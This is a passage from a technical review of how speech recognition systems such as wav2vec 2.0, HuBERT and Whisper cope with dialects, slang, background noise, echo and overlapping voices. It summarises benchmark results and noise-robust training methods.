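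Newer systems have not reliably closed such gaps. Scott and colleagues again found differences between ethnic groups in four commercial services. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. The gap between standard accents and the worst-recognised accent shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. None of the sets included African American English, so this is evidence about accents, not dialect grammar.

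Low error rates are possible, however. Chang and colleagues cite an error rate of 11.2% on CORAAL for Google's Universal Speech Model, which combines self-supervised pretraining on 12 million hours of YouTube audio with fine-tuning on transcribed speech from YouTube and elsewhere.

### When transcribers disagree

The error rates above are measured against a reference transcript that is assumed to be correct, but professional transcribers can write the same conversation in different ways. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared six transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL: one by linguists, three by commercial transcribers, one by Whisper and one by a recogniser from the transcription company Rev.

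When the researchers scored one human transcript against another, the word error rate was between 10% and 20%. The error rates of the two recognisers changed by as much as 5% depending on which human transcript served as the reference. An error rate of 15% on this kind of speech could therefore mean that a system is about as close to the reference as a second professional transcriber would be. Disagreement between transcribers cannot explain the much higher error rates for wav2vec 2.0.

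Heuser and colleagues counted three types of difference. The most common was whether the transcriber had included fillers, repetitions and restarts. Dialect grammar came second, and choices between forms such as "gonna" and "going to" accounted for very few differences.

Grammar matters more for meaning and for how a transcript represents the speaker. Rev asks transcribers in its style guide to follow English grammar conventions while "maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". For a sentence such as "they walking", those two instructions conflict. One transcriber may keep the speaker's words and another may add "are". If the model outputs "they are walking", its error rate is 50% against the first transcript and zero against the second.

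Models also learn these habits from their training transcripts. The output of Rev's recogniser most closely matched the transcripts by Rev's transcribers, who had produced its training data. A court may need a record of every restart, but someone summarising a meeting probably doesn't, so a company should decide whether it wants fillers and dialect grammar in its transcripts before anyone writes the reference transcripts for its tests.

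### Tests of slang

The few direct tests of how well recognisers handle slang are small. The most careful are two informal experiments by Will Somers, a linguistics student at the University of Melbourne. The first, reported in *Automatic Speech Recognition Models, Neologisms, and Colloquial Language*, used four expressions that Whisper had repeatedly got wrong in an older recording. They included "what's your rego number" ("rego" is Australian for a vehicle's registration) and "Pre-88er", a name for a police officer in New South Wales who joined before 1988.

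Somers used all four in two new conversations in a restaurant. Whisper transcribed three of them correctly at least once, so its earlier mistakes on those three came from how the speaker said them or from the recording. It never transcribed "Pre-88er" correctly. Its attempts included "prairie odour" and "pre-A data".

To test how well people would do, Somers played a ten-second clip to 12 friends in the second experiment in *Humans vs machines* and gave them the rest of the sentence in writing. Only two identified "Pre-88er". Most of the others guessed an ordinary English word, such as "predator" or "creator". Four of the answers arrived on a single form, so the sample is even smaller than it looks. When Somers showed the participants the correct answer, all but one agreed with it. As with the place names that human checkers missed in other studies, people seem to accept whatever plausible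 text is in front of them. They may also need to know a slang word already to recognise it, so the people who transcribe a test set should belong to the group that uses the slang.

A 2025 University of Groningen blog post, *Can Automatic Speech Recognition Keep Up with Buzzwords?*, describes an informal check of a Chinese video-editing app, which transcribed "ick" as "egg" and "gyat" as "get". A language model can cause errors like these, but the app's design isn't public, and four or five examples are too few to estimate an error rate.

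Larger tests of slang use written text. Zheng and colleagues collected 2,505 new words and expressions. *Far Out* (2026), which tests language models on Australian and Indian slang, started with 3,480 phrases from Wiktionary, and native speakers rejected all but 377. A team building a slang test from an online dictionary will probably have to discard most of the entries.

Ordinary word error rates don't show how well a model handles slang. If a 1,000-word conversation contains five slang words and the model gets all five wrong, its error rate rises by only half a percentage point. To measure a product's performance on slang, a team has to list the slang its customers use and count the errors on those words separately.

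### Conversational audio and text

The evidence that more conversational training data helps is stronger for audio than for text. WavLM had by far the lowest error rate on CORAAL in Chang and colleagues' comparison. Its pretraining audio includes podcasts and YouTube videos, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were pretrained on audiobooks. WavLM also trains on speech with added noise, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of conversational audio. Chang and colleagues also cite a project that used a dialect classifier to find African American English in a large collection of recordings. Self-training on those recordings reduced the gap in error rates by 38.5%.

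Riviere and colleagues suggested that a language model built purely from conversations might work better than one built from books or web pages, but they didn't test one. General web text may contain too little of this kind of language. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English. A company's own transcripts of customer calls would be a better source if the transcribers kept the callers' slang and grammar.

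### Word lists and context prompts

A custom word list is a quicker way to handle known slang, names and product terms. With a CTC model, the simplest method is to add a bonus to the score of any candidate that contains a listed word. In the "ick" example, a bonus of 3 would change the output from "egg" to "ick".

Too large a bonus causes the opposite mistake. Suppose someone says "egg" but the recording is muffled, so "egg" and "ick" match the audio equally well. The language model would score "egg" 6.4 points higher, but a bonus of 7 for "ick" would make the system transcribe "ick" instead. Short slang words that sound like common ones are therefore riskier to list than long names.

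Huber and Waibel (2026) tested more advanced methods in *How to Recognize New Words*. They trained two additions to Whisper that accept a word list. The first searches the list for a relevant entry at each step, and the second adds every entry to the decoder's vocabulary. They also tested three speech models that contain large language models and take the words in a written prompt. The table shows error rates on the listed words in YouTube recordings.

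| System | No list | Only the words in the recording | Those words plus 250 irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, list search | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Whisper, added vocabulary | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR, prompt | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni, prompt | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR, prompt | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

The added vocabulary removed 88% of the errors on listed words, but the overall error rate fell only from 5.8% to 4.9% because such words are rare. The prompted models also did well with a short, accurate list, but lost much of the benefit when the prompt contained hundreds of irrelevant words. They did better on words near the start of the prompt, so the most important words should come first.

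The version of Whisper with added vocabulary was particularly prone to inserting words that nobody had said. When Huber and Waibel gave it 250 words, none of which was the rare word in the recording, its overall error rate on company earnings calls rose from 13.5% to 16.0%, mostly because of insertions. The version that searches the word list was less affected, with an error rate of 14.3%.

Filtering the list can help. Huber and Waibel used Qwen3-Omni to check whether each word on the list was present in a recording, then gave the speech models only the words that passed. With 250 irrelevant words on the original list, this lowered VibeVoice-ASR's error rate on listed words in the earnings calls from 16.4% to 12.1%. However, the method checks every word separately, which would be slow and expensive for live captions.

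Real products are unlikely to match the best of these figures, because nobody knows in advance which rare words a caller will use. The tests covered names, acronyms and technical terms rather than slang, and none of the systems was a wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT recogniser with a CTC output. A sensible trial would use a short list of slang from the company's own calls. It would also include recordings without those words, to count how often the system inserts them by mistake.

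Someone also has to keep the list up to date. *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a way to reduce this work. The recogniser builds a model of a new word from untranscribed audio and then makes fewer errors when the word occurs again.

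## Background noise, echo and competing voices

People often use voice products in cars, shops and kitchens, where the microphone also picks up engines, music and other people. A model that copes with a customer's accent and vocabulary in a quiet room can still fail there. How badly it fails depends on the kind of noise as well as its loudness.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

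$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_s}{P_n}$$

Here $P_s$ is the average power of the speech (the mean of its squared samples) and $P_n$ is the average power of the noise. At 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 20 dB it has 100 times. At 0 dB the two are equal, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger.

Most experiments start with clean recordings and add noise to them. To reach a chosen SNR, a program multiplies every noise sample by

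$$g = \sqrt{\frac{P_s}{P_n \times 10^{\text{SNR}/10}}}$$

and adds the result to the speech. Suppose the speech has a power of 0.04 and the noise 0.01. For an SNR of 10 dB, the noise power has to fall to 0.004, so $g$ is $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. For 0 dB, $g$ is 2.

Two recordings labelled "10 dB" can contain different amounts of noise. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) measures power only over the non-silent parts of a recording, while the program that mixes WavLM's training audio averages over the whole recording. If half of a recording is silence, averaging over all of it halves the measured speech power, so the program adds noise that is 3 dB quieter for the same label. An average also doesn't show when the noise occurs. A slammed door may completely cover one word and leave the rest untouched, while a fan with the same average power runs under every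 word.

### How different sounds interfere

Ahn, Jang and Kim (2025), in *HuBERT-VIC*, added three kinds of noise to LibriSpeech test-clean. The table shows word error rates for an ordinary HuBERT model that was pretrained and fine-tuned only on clean audiobooks and used a language model. Its error rate without added noise was 3.4%.

| SNR | Babble (many voices at once) | Music | Natural sounds |
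|---|---|---|---|
| 15 dB | 4.6% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 dB | 7.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| 5 dB | 20.6% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| 0 dB | 60.7% | 35.0% | 22.8% |

The type of noise hardly matters at 15 dB, but at 0 dB babble causes more than two and a half times as many errors as natural sounds.

Steady noise does the least harm when it lies outside the frequencies that distinguish speech sounds. The hum inside a car is mostly low-pitched, so many consonants remain clear. The noise of a vacuum cleaner is also fairly steady, but it covers a wide range of frequencies and can hide weak consonants such as "f" and "th". Music changes from moment to moment, and its notes overlap with the frequencies of vowels. Babble is the hardest of these because it is made up of speech, with a spectrum and rhythm similar to those of the voice the model should transcribe.

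Echo adds delayed copies of the speaker's own voice. If an echo lasts 400 milliseconds, each sound spills into the model's next 20 slices. The vowel in "cat" may fill the short silence before the "t", and that silence is one of the cues that a "t" is there. Turning up the volume doesn't help, because the echo gets louder too. Echo and noise get louder relative to the voice as the speaker moves away from the microphone, which is probably why wav2vec 2.0 did much worse on the AMI meetings with a distant microphone than with headsets.

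Narrowband phone calls carry nothing above 4,000 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies, and a bad connection can drop pieces of a word. In *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajendran and Zou (2022) deleted short chunks from LibriSpeech recordings, and in separate tests added white noise or changed the speed. HuBERT coped better than wav2vec 2.0 but ran about 25% slower. However, they compared a large HuBERT model with a small wav2vec 2.0 model, so the difference may come from size rather than the training method.

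Rajendran and Zou also compared the outputs of each wav2vec 2.0 layer for clean and noisy versions of the same speech. The difference shrank towards the later layers, except at layer 11 of 12, so the network removes some of the noise as it processes the audio. The model had been fine-tuned on transcripts and may have learned to remove noise during that training.

Engineers often compress models to fit on phones or in cars. Rajendran and Zou tested DistilHuBERT, a small network trained to imitate HuBERT's layers. On recordings from TIMIT, a collection of short read sentences, it coped better with the same kinds of damage than wav2vec 2.0 did. They did not run the full HuBERT model on TIMIT, so the result does not show how much robustness HuBERT loses when compressed. Teams should repeat their noise tests after compressing a model.

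### Competing voices

When two people talk at once, a CTC model still produces a single line of text, and its training transcripts normally contain only one speaker's words. If both voices are equally loud, nothing in the audio identifies the intended speaker. The model may switch between them mid-sentence or combine their sounds into words that neither person said. Even if it transcribes both people correctly, the scoring program counts every word from the background speaker as an insertion.

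Chen and colleagues added a second sound to 20% of the recordings during WavLM's pretraining. In the two versions with the most training audio, that sound is another voice 90% of the time and noise 10%, so only 2% of all recordings have added noise. The smallest version gets no added noise. The second voice is between 5 dB quieter and 5 dB louder than the main one and covers less than half of the recording. Because the network must always predict the sound groups of the main speaker, it can learn to follow whoever talks for longer. This helps when a colleague briefly interrupts someone dictating a letter, but it is the wrong rule when a driver says "stop" while the radio news is on, because the newsreader talks for longer.

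Chen and colleagues also pretrained the smallest version without the mixing. They froze each network and trained a recogniser on top of it.

| WavLM version | WER on LibriSpeech | WER on unfamiliar speech | Error in tracking who is speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with mixing | 6.2% | 42.8% | 4.6% |
| Small, without mixing | 6.1% | 43.6% | 6.0% |
| Small, with mixing and 94,000 hours of varied audio | 5.6% | 38.3% | 3.5% |

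Mixing clearly helped the network track speakers but barely improved its transcripts. More varied audio and longer training improved the transcripts much more. WavLM's low error rate on CORAAL is therefore probably due more to the podcasts and YouTube videos in its training data than to the added voices. None of these tests directly measured recognition of overlapping speech.

A more direct remedy is to separate the voices before recognition. On the LibriCSS benchmark, a speech separation system that used WavLM led to 27.7% fewer word errors than an earlier one. The product still has to identify which separated voice belongs to its user.

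### Noise-aware pretraining

Ordinary wav2vec 2.0 pretraining can reward a network for tracking changing noise, because the noise is also in the targets. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Noise-Robust Self-Supervised Pre-Training Model Based Speech Representation Learning*, removed this reward by taking the targets from clean speech. Their enhanced wav2vec 2.0 works as follows:

1. The program takes a clean recording and makes a noisy copy, with a random noise and an SNR between 0 and 25 dB.
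2. Both versions go through the same waveform encoder, which gives a noisy vector $z^{\text{noisy}}_t$ and a clean vector $z^{\text{clean}}_t$ for each slice.
3. The program hides some of the noisy vectors, and the Transformer uses the remaining ones to make a prediction $c_t$ for each gap.
4. The quantiser rounds the clean vector to a sound unit, which becomes the target $q_t$.
5. The network has to pick this clean target from among 100 decoys.

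The contrastive loss has the same form as before, but information about the noise no longer helps to minimise it. A further term, the consistency loss, penalises the encoder directly when the two versions of a slice produce different vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \lVert z^{\text{noisy}}_t - z^{\text{clean}}_t \rVert_2$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_m + 0.1\mathcal{L}_d + 10\mathcal{L}_f + \mathcal{L}_c$, where $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the diversity term from wav2vec 2.0 and $\mathcal{L}_f$ discourages large encoder outputs.

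Zhu and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned a network about half the size of the smallest standard wav2vec 2.0 model on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and used no language model, so all their error rates are high. The table compares four versions at an SNR of 5 dB.

| Noise | No pretraining, clean fine-tuning | Clean pretraining, noisy fine-tuning | Noisy pretraining, noisy fine-tuning | Noisy pretraining with clean targets, noisy fine-tuning |
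|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 27.1% | 19.0% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| Traffic | 57.8% | 34.2% | 27.9% | 22.3% |
| Café | 68.9% | 36.4% | 28.0% | 24.7% |
| Air conditioner or vacuum cleaner | 79.6% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 32.4% |
| Babble | 93.1% | 58.3% | 47.4% | 41.0% |
| None | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

Clean targets reduced errors on clean speech and under every type of noise. Some of the benefit depends on matching the pretraining noise to the test noise. When the pretraining noise came from a different collection, the error rate for babble rose from 41.0% to 46.2%, though the rate for café noise barely changed.

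Zhu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean speech as tiny, but the 11.0% in the last row comes from a model without any pretraining. They didn't test a model trained on clean audio in both stages, which would probably have done better than 11.0%, so their results can't show the full loss.

Ahn and colleagues did make that comparison. They started with two copies of a pretrained HuBERT model. One copy stays fixed and receives the clean recording, while the other receives a noisy version and trains on HuBERT's usual task. An extra loss pulls the second copy's final outputs towards those of the first. Two smaller terms keep the outputs varied and stop different parts of them from carrying the same information. They then fine-tuned all the models on clean speech only.

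| Pretraining | No noise | Natural sounds, 15 dB | Babble, 5 dB | Babble, 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.4% | 4.1% | 20.6% | 60.7% |
| Noisy | 4.3% | 4.7% | 7.4% | 17.2% |
| Noisy, with clean guidance | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.7% | 13.4% |

Ordinary noisy pretraining prevented most of the errors in loud babble but made the model worse on clean speech and in mild noise. Clean guidance removed this drawback. Most of the improvement came from matching the clean outputs. In a test with music and natural sounds at 5 to 10 dB, the error rate was 5.4% with ordinary noisy pretraining, 4.4% with the matching term and 4.2% with all three terms.

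These methods need a clean version of every recording, which a company with thousands of hours of noisy calls doesn't have. The method in *Robust Data2vec* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) may suit such a company better. In data2vec, a "student" network fills gaps in the audio by predicting the outputs of a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of the student's. Robust data2vec gives the teacher the original recording and the student a copy with added noise. The original recordings came from CHiME-4, which already contains noisy speech, so the teacher's version only has to be less noisy than the student's.

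Robust data2vec also adds a contrastive loss that uses shuffled patches of the network's outputs as decoys. These resemble speech features at a small scale but have no meaningful order, so the network can't find the right target from small-scale texture alone. Later in training, the program drops the decoys that have become too easy to reject.

The CHiME-4 test recordings contain real noise, and the speakers read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. All the models in the table were fine-tuned on CHiME-4 transcripts.

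| Model | Without a language model | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| HuBERT | 17.0% | 7.1% |
| Enhanced wav2vec 2.0 | 15.6% | 6.4% |
| data2vec | 15.7% | 6.5% |
| Robust data2vec | 12.8% | 5.8% |

The added contrastive loss accounts for about half of the improvement over data2vec, the shuffled decoys for just under a third, and dropping the easy decoys for the rest. Enhanced wav2vec 2.0 made only 10% fewer errors than the original here, a much smaller reduction than in artificial babble or traffic noise. A language model removed more errors than any change to pretraining, but the sentences came from newspapers, and it would help less with a casual conversation in a café.

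### Adding noise during fine-tuning

A team that can't do more pretraining can instead add noise to the transcribed recordings it uses for fine-tuning. The transcripts stay the same, so the model learns to produce the same letters with and without the noise. In the experiments on enhanced wav2vec 2.0, this worked much better after pretraining. Without pretraining, noisy fine-tuning lowered the error rate on babble at 5 dB from 93.1% to 70.8% but raised it on clean speech from 11.0% to 25.0%. After clean pretraining, the same noisy fine-tuning gave error rates of 58.3% on babble and 14.0% on clean speech.

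In the master's thesis *Enhancing Automatic Speech Recognition in Vehicular Environments*, Zhu (2024) studied how closely the noise added in training has to match the noise in use. Zhu took a wav2vec 2.0 model already fine-tuned on 960 hours of LibriSpeech and trained one version further on speech with vehicle noise, and another on speech with noise from airports, cafés, hospitals, underground trains and vacuum cleaners. SNRs ranged from −20 to 20 dB.

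| Noise added in fine-tuning | Vehicle noise | Public places | Clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 56.7% | 3.4% |
| Vehicle | 11.3% | 59.1% | 4.1% |
| Public places | 16.1% | 43.5% | 4.0% |

Training with vehicle noise reduced errors in vehicles by 43% but slightly increased them in public places. Training with the more varied noise from public places reduced errors in both settings. Both versions made about 20% more errors on clean speech, which matters if most customers call from quiet rooms.

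The gain in vehicles is probably overstated. All the vehicle noise came from two recordings of less than four minutes each, one inside a Volvo and one inside a Leopard military vehicle, and the thesis apparently used them for both training and testing. The model may have adapted to those two recordings rather than to vehicle noise in general. A carmaker would need to test with vehicles, speeds and road surfaces not used in training.

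### Cleaning the audio first

Removing noise before recognition can make a transcript worse even when the audio sounds better. Chondhekar and colleagues at the Indian health technology company EkaCare recorded 500 mock medical consultations in English. They added nine kinds and levels of noise, then transcribed every recording with and without a noise remover called MetricGAN+. MetricGAN+ estimates how much of the sound at each moment and frequency is speech, turns down the rest and rebuilds the waveform. It is trained to produce audio that should sound good to people.

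Cleaning increased the error rate in all 40 comparisons (four recognisers, each tested on the original recordings and in nine noise conditions). The table shows results for continuous hospital noise at 10 dB. The scores are word error rates after extra normalisation, so that "5mg" matches "five milligrams".

| Recogniser | Noisy audio | Cleaned audio |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% |
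| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Parrotlet-a, EkaCare's own model | 4.2% | 9.2% |

Cleaning the original recordings added 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points to the error rate, so it damages speech that was already clear. It probably removes quiet consonants along with the noise and leaves distortions that were rare in the recognisers' training data.

This is strong evidence against adding a noise remover without testing it, but Chondhekar and colleagues tried only one remover and no wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT recogniser. Noise removal can help when the recogniser is trained with it. In their work on enhanced wav2vec 2.0, Zhu and colleagues cite an older supervised model that had an error rate of 62.5% in traffic noise at 5 dB. A version that included a noise remover and had trained on noisy speech reduced this to 30.3%, while its error rate on clean speech rose by only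 0.6 points. Enhanced wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of 22.3% in the same noise.

Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often apply noise suppression or echo cancellation by default, to make calls easier for people to follow. Many teams therefore clean their audio without intending to, and engineers should compare transcripts with these settings on and off before they buy or build anything else.

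### Adaptation at the time of use

A model can also adjust to each recording as it arrives, without a transcript, but it is difficult to find something for it to learn from. One method, SUTA, adjusts the model to make it more certain of its own predictions. If the model is confidently wrong, this reinforces the mistake.

*Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (Fang, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes ASR-TRA, a system that adapts a speech recogniser to each recording. The system produces several possible transcripts, and a separate model, CLAP, scores how well each one matches the sound. ASR-TRA then updates the recogniser to make the higher-scoring transcripts more likely, transcribes the recording again and restores the original settings before the next one. Fang and colleagues tested it on the smallest version of Whisper, using LibriSpeech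 test-other with noise at 10 dB.

| Noise | No adaptation | SUTA | ASR-TRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door shutting | 23.1% | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| Babble | 36.9% | 40.1% | 31.4% |
| Copy machine | 39.4% | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| Neighbours | 40.8% | 33.8% | 35.8% |
| Average of eight types | 32.7% | 32.3% | 28.6% |

SUTA made transcripts worse under three of the eight types of noise. In another test, Fang and colleagues picked the 100 noisy recordings on which Whisper was most confident. Whisper's error rate on these recordings was 83.6%. SUTA raised it to 122.4%, while ASR-TRA lowered it to 45.2%. A product that uses the model's confidence to choose which transcripts people check could therefore miss some of the worst ones, at least with a model this small.

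ASR-TRA made 12% fewer errors on average, but took about 0.7 seconds per recording on a powerful graphics processor. Users would notice that delay in a voice menu. The system also resets after every recording, so it can't adapt over time to the sound of a customer's kitchen or car. For most products, a larger recogniser or one trained with noisy audio is probably a better choice.

### Accent, speed and noise together

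Customers present several of these difficulties at once. For *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded 3.9 hours of speech about research papers from three people, with Australian, Indian and northern Chinese accents. In some recordings, the Chinese speaker joined in to ask questions. They tested three systems on the original recordings, on versions played at 1.5 times the speed, and on versions with white noise added. The table shows results for two of the systems.

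| Condition | System | Australian | Australian with added speaker | Indian | Indian with added speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Whisper | 18.2% | 15.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Normal | CrisperWhisper | 5.1% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 times speed | Whisper | 26.0% | 23.6% | 14.8% | 16.5% |
| 1.5 times speed | CrisperWhisper | 25.6% | 25.7% | 17.1% | 19.1% |
| White noise | Whisper | 22.5% | 19.1% | 14.7% | 15.4% |
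| White noise | CrisperWhisper | 10.9% | 12.4% | 9.5% | 17.9% |

Speed raised the error rate most and erased nearly all of CrisperWhisper's advantage over Whisper. The effects of noise and an added speaker do not combine predictably. For CrisperWhisper on the Indian speaker, noise alone added 5.4 points to the error rate and the added speaker alone added 0.6, but the two together added 13.9. For Whisper on the same Indian speaker, the combined effect was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate effects. A team therefore can't predict the error rate for a noisy, accented conversation by adding up figures from separate tests.

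The experiment used only one person per accent, so the effect of an accent can't be separated from that of an individual's way of speaking. The added speaker took turns with the other person, so the experiment didn't test overlapping voices. CrisperWhisper produced the first draft of the reference transcripts, which people then corrected, and any mistakes they missed would count in its favour. Jin and colleagues never tested speed and noise together, and none of the three systems was a wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT recogniser.

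The noise level is also unclear. Jin and colleagues describe it only as "-10dB background white noise". If this is an SNR, the noise had ten times the power of the speech, and an error rate of 10.9% would be remarkable. More likely, the noise was 10 dB quieter than the speech (an SNR of +10 dB), or −10 dB was a volume setting in the mixing software. In the last case, the SNR would depend on how loudly each person spoke, so these figures can't be compared with results from other studies.

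### Real background audio

Hume AI, a company that sells voice technology, built *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) from recordings with their original background sound. The benchmark includes 315 online video clips with background noise, such as traffic or restaurant chatter, and 145 with mostly instrumental music. At least three people checked each transcript. The researchers tested about 40 commercial and open systems.

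| Systems | Music | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best overall | 2.6% to 4.0% | 12.5% to 19.5% |
| Median of all systems | 4.8% | 20.5% |
| CrisperWhisper | 7.3% | 57.2% |

Noise caused about four times as many errors as music for the median system, a much wider gap than Ahn and colleagues found with artificial mixtures. Ayllon and colleagues conclude that music is close to solved and that chatter is the real difficulty, because it contains speech. Part of the gap may instead arise because the clips with music and the clips with noise come from different videos, and the comparison doesn't hold the SNR constant. Video makers often add music after recording and keep it quiet enough for viewers to follow the speech, but they can't control the noise level in a restaurant. Either way, an average over all "background audio" would hide from a product team the clips on which the system fails.

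CrisperWhisper was the most accurate system in PAREDA and by far the clearest outlier here. Its ranking in quiet meeting rooms, even with white noise added, did not predict how it would cope with real noise.

The benchmark also has 15.4 hours of two-person conversations, some with overlapping speech or other people talking in the background. The best system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 6.5%, the median was 9.6% and the worst was 31.5%. These rates are lower than those for the noisy clips, but they don't show how well the systems handle overlapping speech, because each conversation was recorded on two channels and the rates cover all the segments, including those in which only one person speaks. A team would have to score the overlapping segments separately to find out.

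### What artificial mixing misses

Artificial mixtures let researchers change the noise while keeping the words and the speaker the same, which real recordings rarely allow. In the air traffic control study, for instance, the noisier test sets also came from different airports. But adding noise to a finished recording leaves out much of what happens when a person talks in a noisy place.

When people can't hear themselves well, they speak louder, at a higher pitch and with longer vowels, which is called the Lombard effect. Audiobook readers in a quiet room don't do this, so adding noise to their recordings later doesn't reproduce it. The Lombard effect could help or hurt recognition, because a louder voice improves the SNR but its altered sounds may be rare in the training audio. Results on emotional speech show that intensity alone isn't the problem. The ten best systems in RW-Voice-EQ Bench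 all had error rates 3 to 5 percentage points higher on excited or amused speech than on angry or frightened speech.

A simple mixture of speech and noise has one voice without echo and one layer of noise at a fixed level. In a real kitchen, the voice and the noise both echo, from different directions. A loud noise can overload the microphone, and the phone's noise suppression then changes the voice and the noise together. People also react to their surroundings by pausing for a passing train, repeating a word or turning away from the phone to answer someone. The thesis on vehicle noise acknowledges that testing on clear audiobook speech with added noise may make a model look better than it would be in use.

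Artificial noise is still useful for training, and for finding out which sounds a model handles worst. To estimate the error rate customers will experience, a team has to record people in the places where they will use the product, with the same microphones and software. CHiME-4 comes closer to this than speech with artificial noise added, but its volunteers read newspaper sentences aloud.

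## Self-supervised models compared with models trained on transcripts

In most of the direct comparisons so far, Whisper and commercial services made fewer errors than wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT on difficult speech. The gap may not be due to self-supervised pretraining, because the models were also trained on very different transcripts. Most versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were fine-tuned on at most 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks, while the original Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied transcribed audio from the internet.

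### Speech Robust Bench

The broadest comparison is *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 20 English recognisers in 114 scenarios, some of them using real recordings. For accents, the researchers chose 640 Common Voice recordings by speakers with non-American accents and kept only those that an automatic quality model rated as clean. For meetings (AMI) and dinner parties (CHiME-6), they used audio from lapel microphones and from a microphone elsewhere in the room.

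For the simulated scenarios, they altered clean audiobooks and TED talks. They added white noise, everyday sounds, music or other voices at four levels, simulated echo and the acoustics of different rooms, and changed the volume, speed, pitch and frequency range. They also tested synthetic speech and audio crafted to fool a recogniser. The paper gives the noise levels as signal-to-noise ratios of 10 to 40 dB in the main text but 0 to 30 dB in the appendix.

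The basic measure is WER degradation, the rise in word error rate, in percentage points, from clean speech to a given scenario. For altered audio, the clean speech is the same recording before the change. Accented speech and meeting recordings have no clean original, so the baseline is LibriSpeech, and the rise also reflects differences in vocabulary and speaking style.

Shah and colleagues then divide the rise by an estimate of how bad the audio sounds:

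$$\text{normalised degradation} = 100 \times \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{scenario}} - \text{WER}_{\text{clean}}}{Q}$$

$Q$ comes from programs that predict how people would rate the sound quality. It is higher for worse audio and has a mean of 50. Dividing by $Q$ gives errors on good audio more weight than errors on audio that people would also find unpleasant.

The word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 large was 20.0 points higher on accented speech than on LibriSpeech, and $Q$ for the accented recordings was 33.1. The score is therefore 100 × 20.0 / 33.1, or about 60 (the published figure, 60.6, differs because these inputs are rounded). The model's word error rate on these recordings was about 23%, so the score is not the percentage of words it got wrong.

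The first column of the table below contains word error rates, averaged over audiobooks and TED talks. The other columns contain normalised scores, and lower is better.

| Model | Clean WER | Accents | Everyday noise | White noise | Close microphone | Distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 60.6 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7% | 41.0 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
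| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 38.9 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 11.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 34.9 | 40.9 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 11.6 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 39.8 | 48.3 |

Parakeet is a supervised model from Nvidia with a Conformer encoder, and RNN-T is a type of transducer.

Readers can compare models' scores within a column, but not across columns. wav2vec 2.0 large scores slightly worse with a close microphone than with a distant one, although its error rate on the AMI meetings was nearly 30 points lower with the close microphone. This happens because the close recordings sound better, so dividing by $Q$ shrinks their errors less. The accent scores have a related problem. $Q$ is low because the researchers deliberately chose clean recordings, and it doesn't measure how hard the accents are to understand.

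Ordinary word error rates are easier to interpret. Adding the published rises to each model's LibriSpeech error rate gives these figures:

| Model | LibriSpeech | Accents | LibriSpeech with noise | Meetings, close microphone | Meetings, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.0% | 23.0% | 17.4% | 33.8% | 62.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 1.8% | 15.3% | 11.0% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
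| HuBERT XL | 2.1% | 15.0% | 13.2% | 29.7% | 53.2% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 19.8% | 33.2% |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6% | 5.4% | 4.2% | 18.6% | 37.5% |

The self-supervised models make at least twice as many errors as Parakeet on accents and noise, even though all three of them are better than Whisper on clean audiobooks. Whisper has the best average normalised score in the study, but Parakeet makes fewer errors in every column except the last. Whisper's degradation looks small partly because its error rate on clean speech is higher. Some of those errors on clean speech may come from the scoring, which ignored only punctuation and capital letters, so a model that writes "23" for "twenty-three" is marked wrong.

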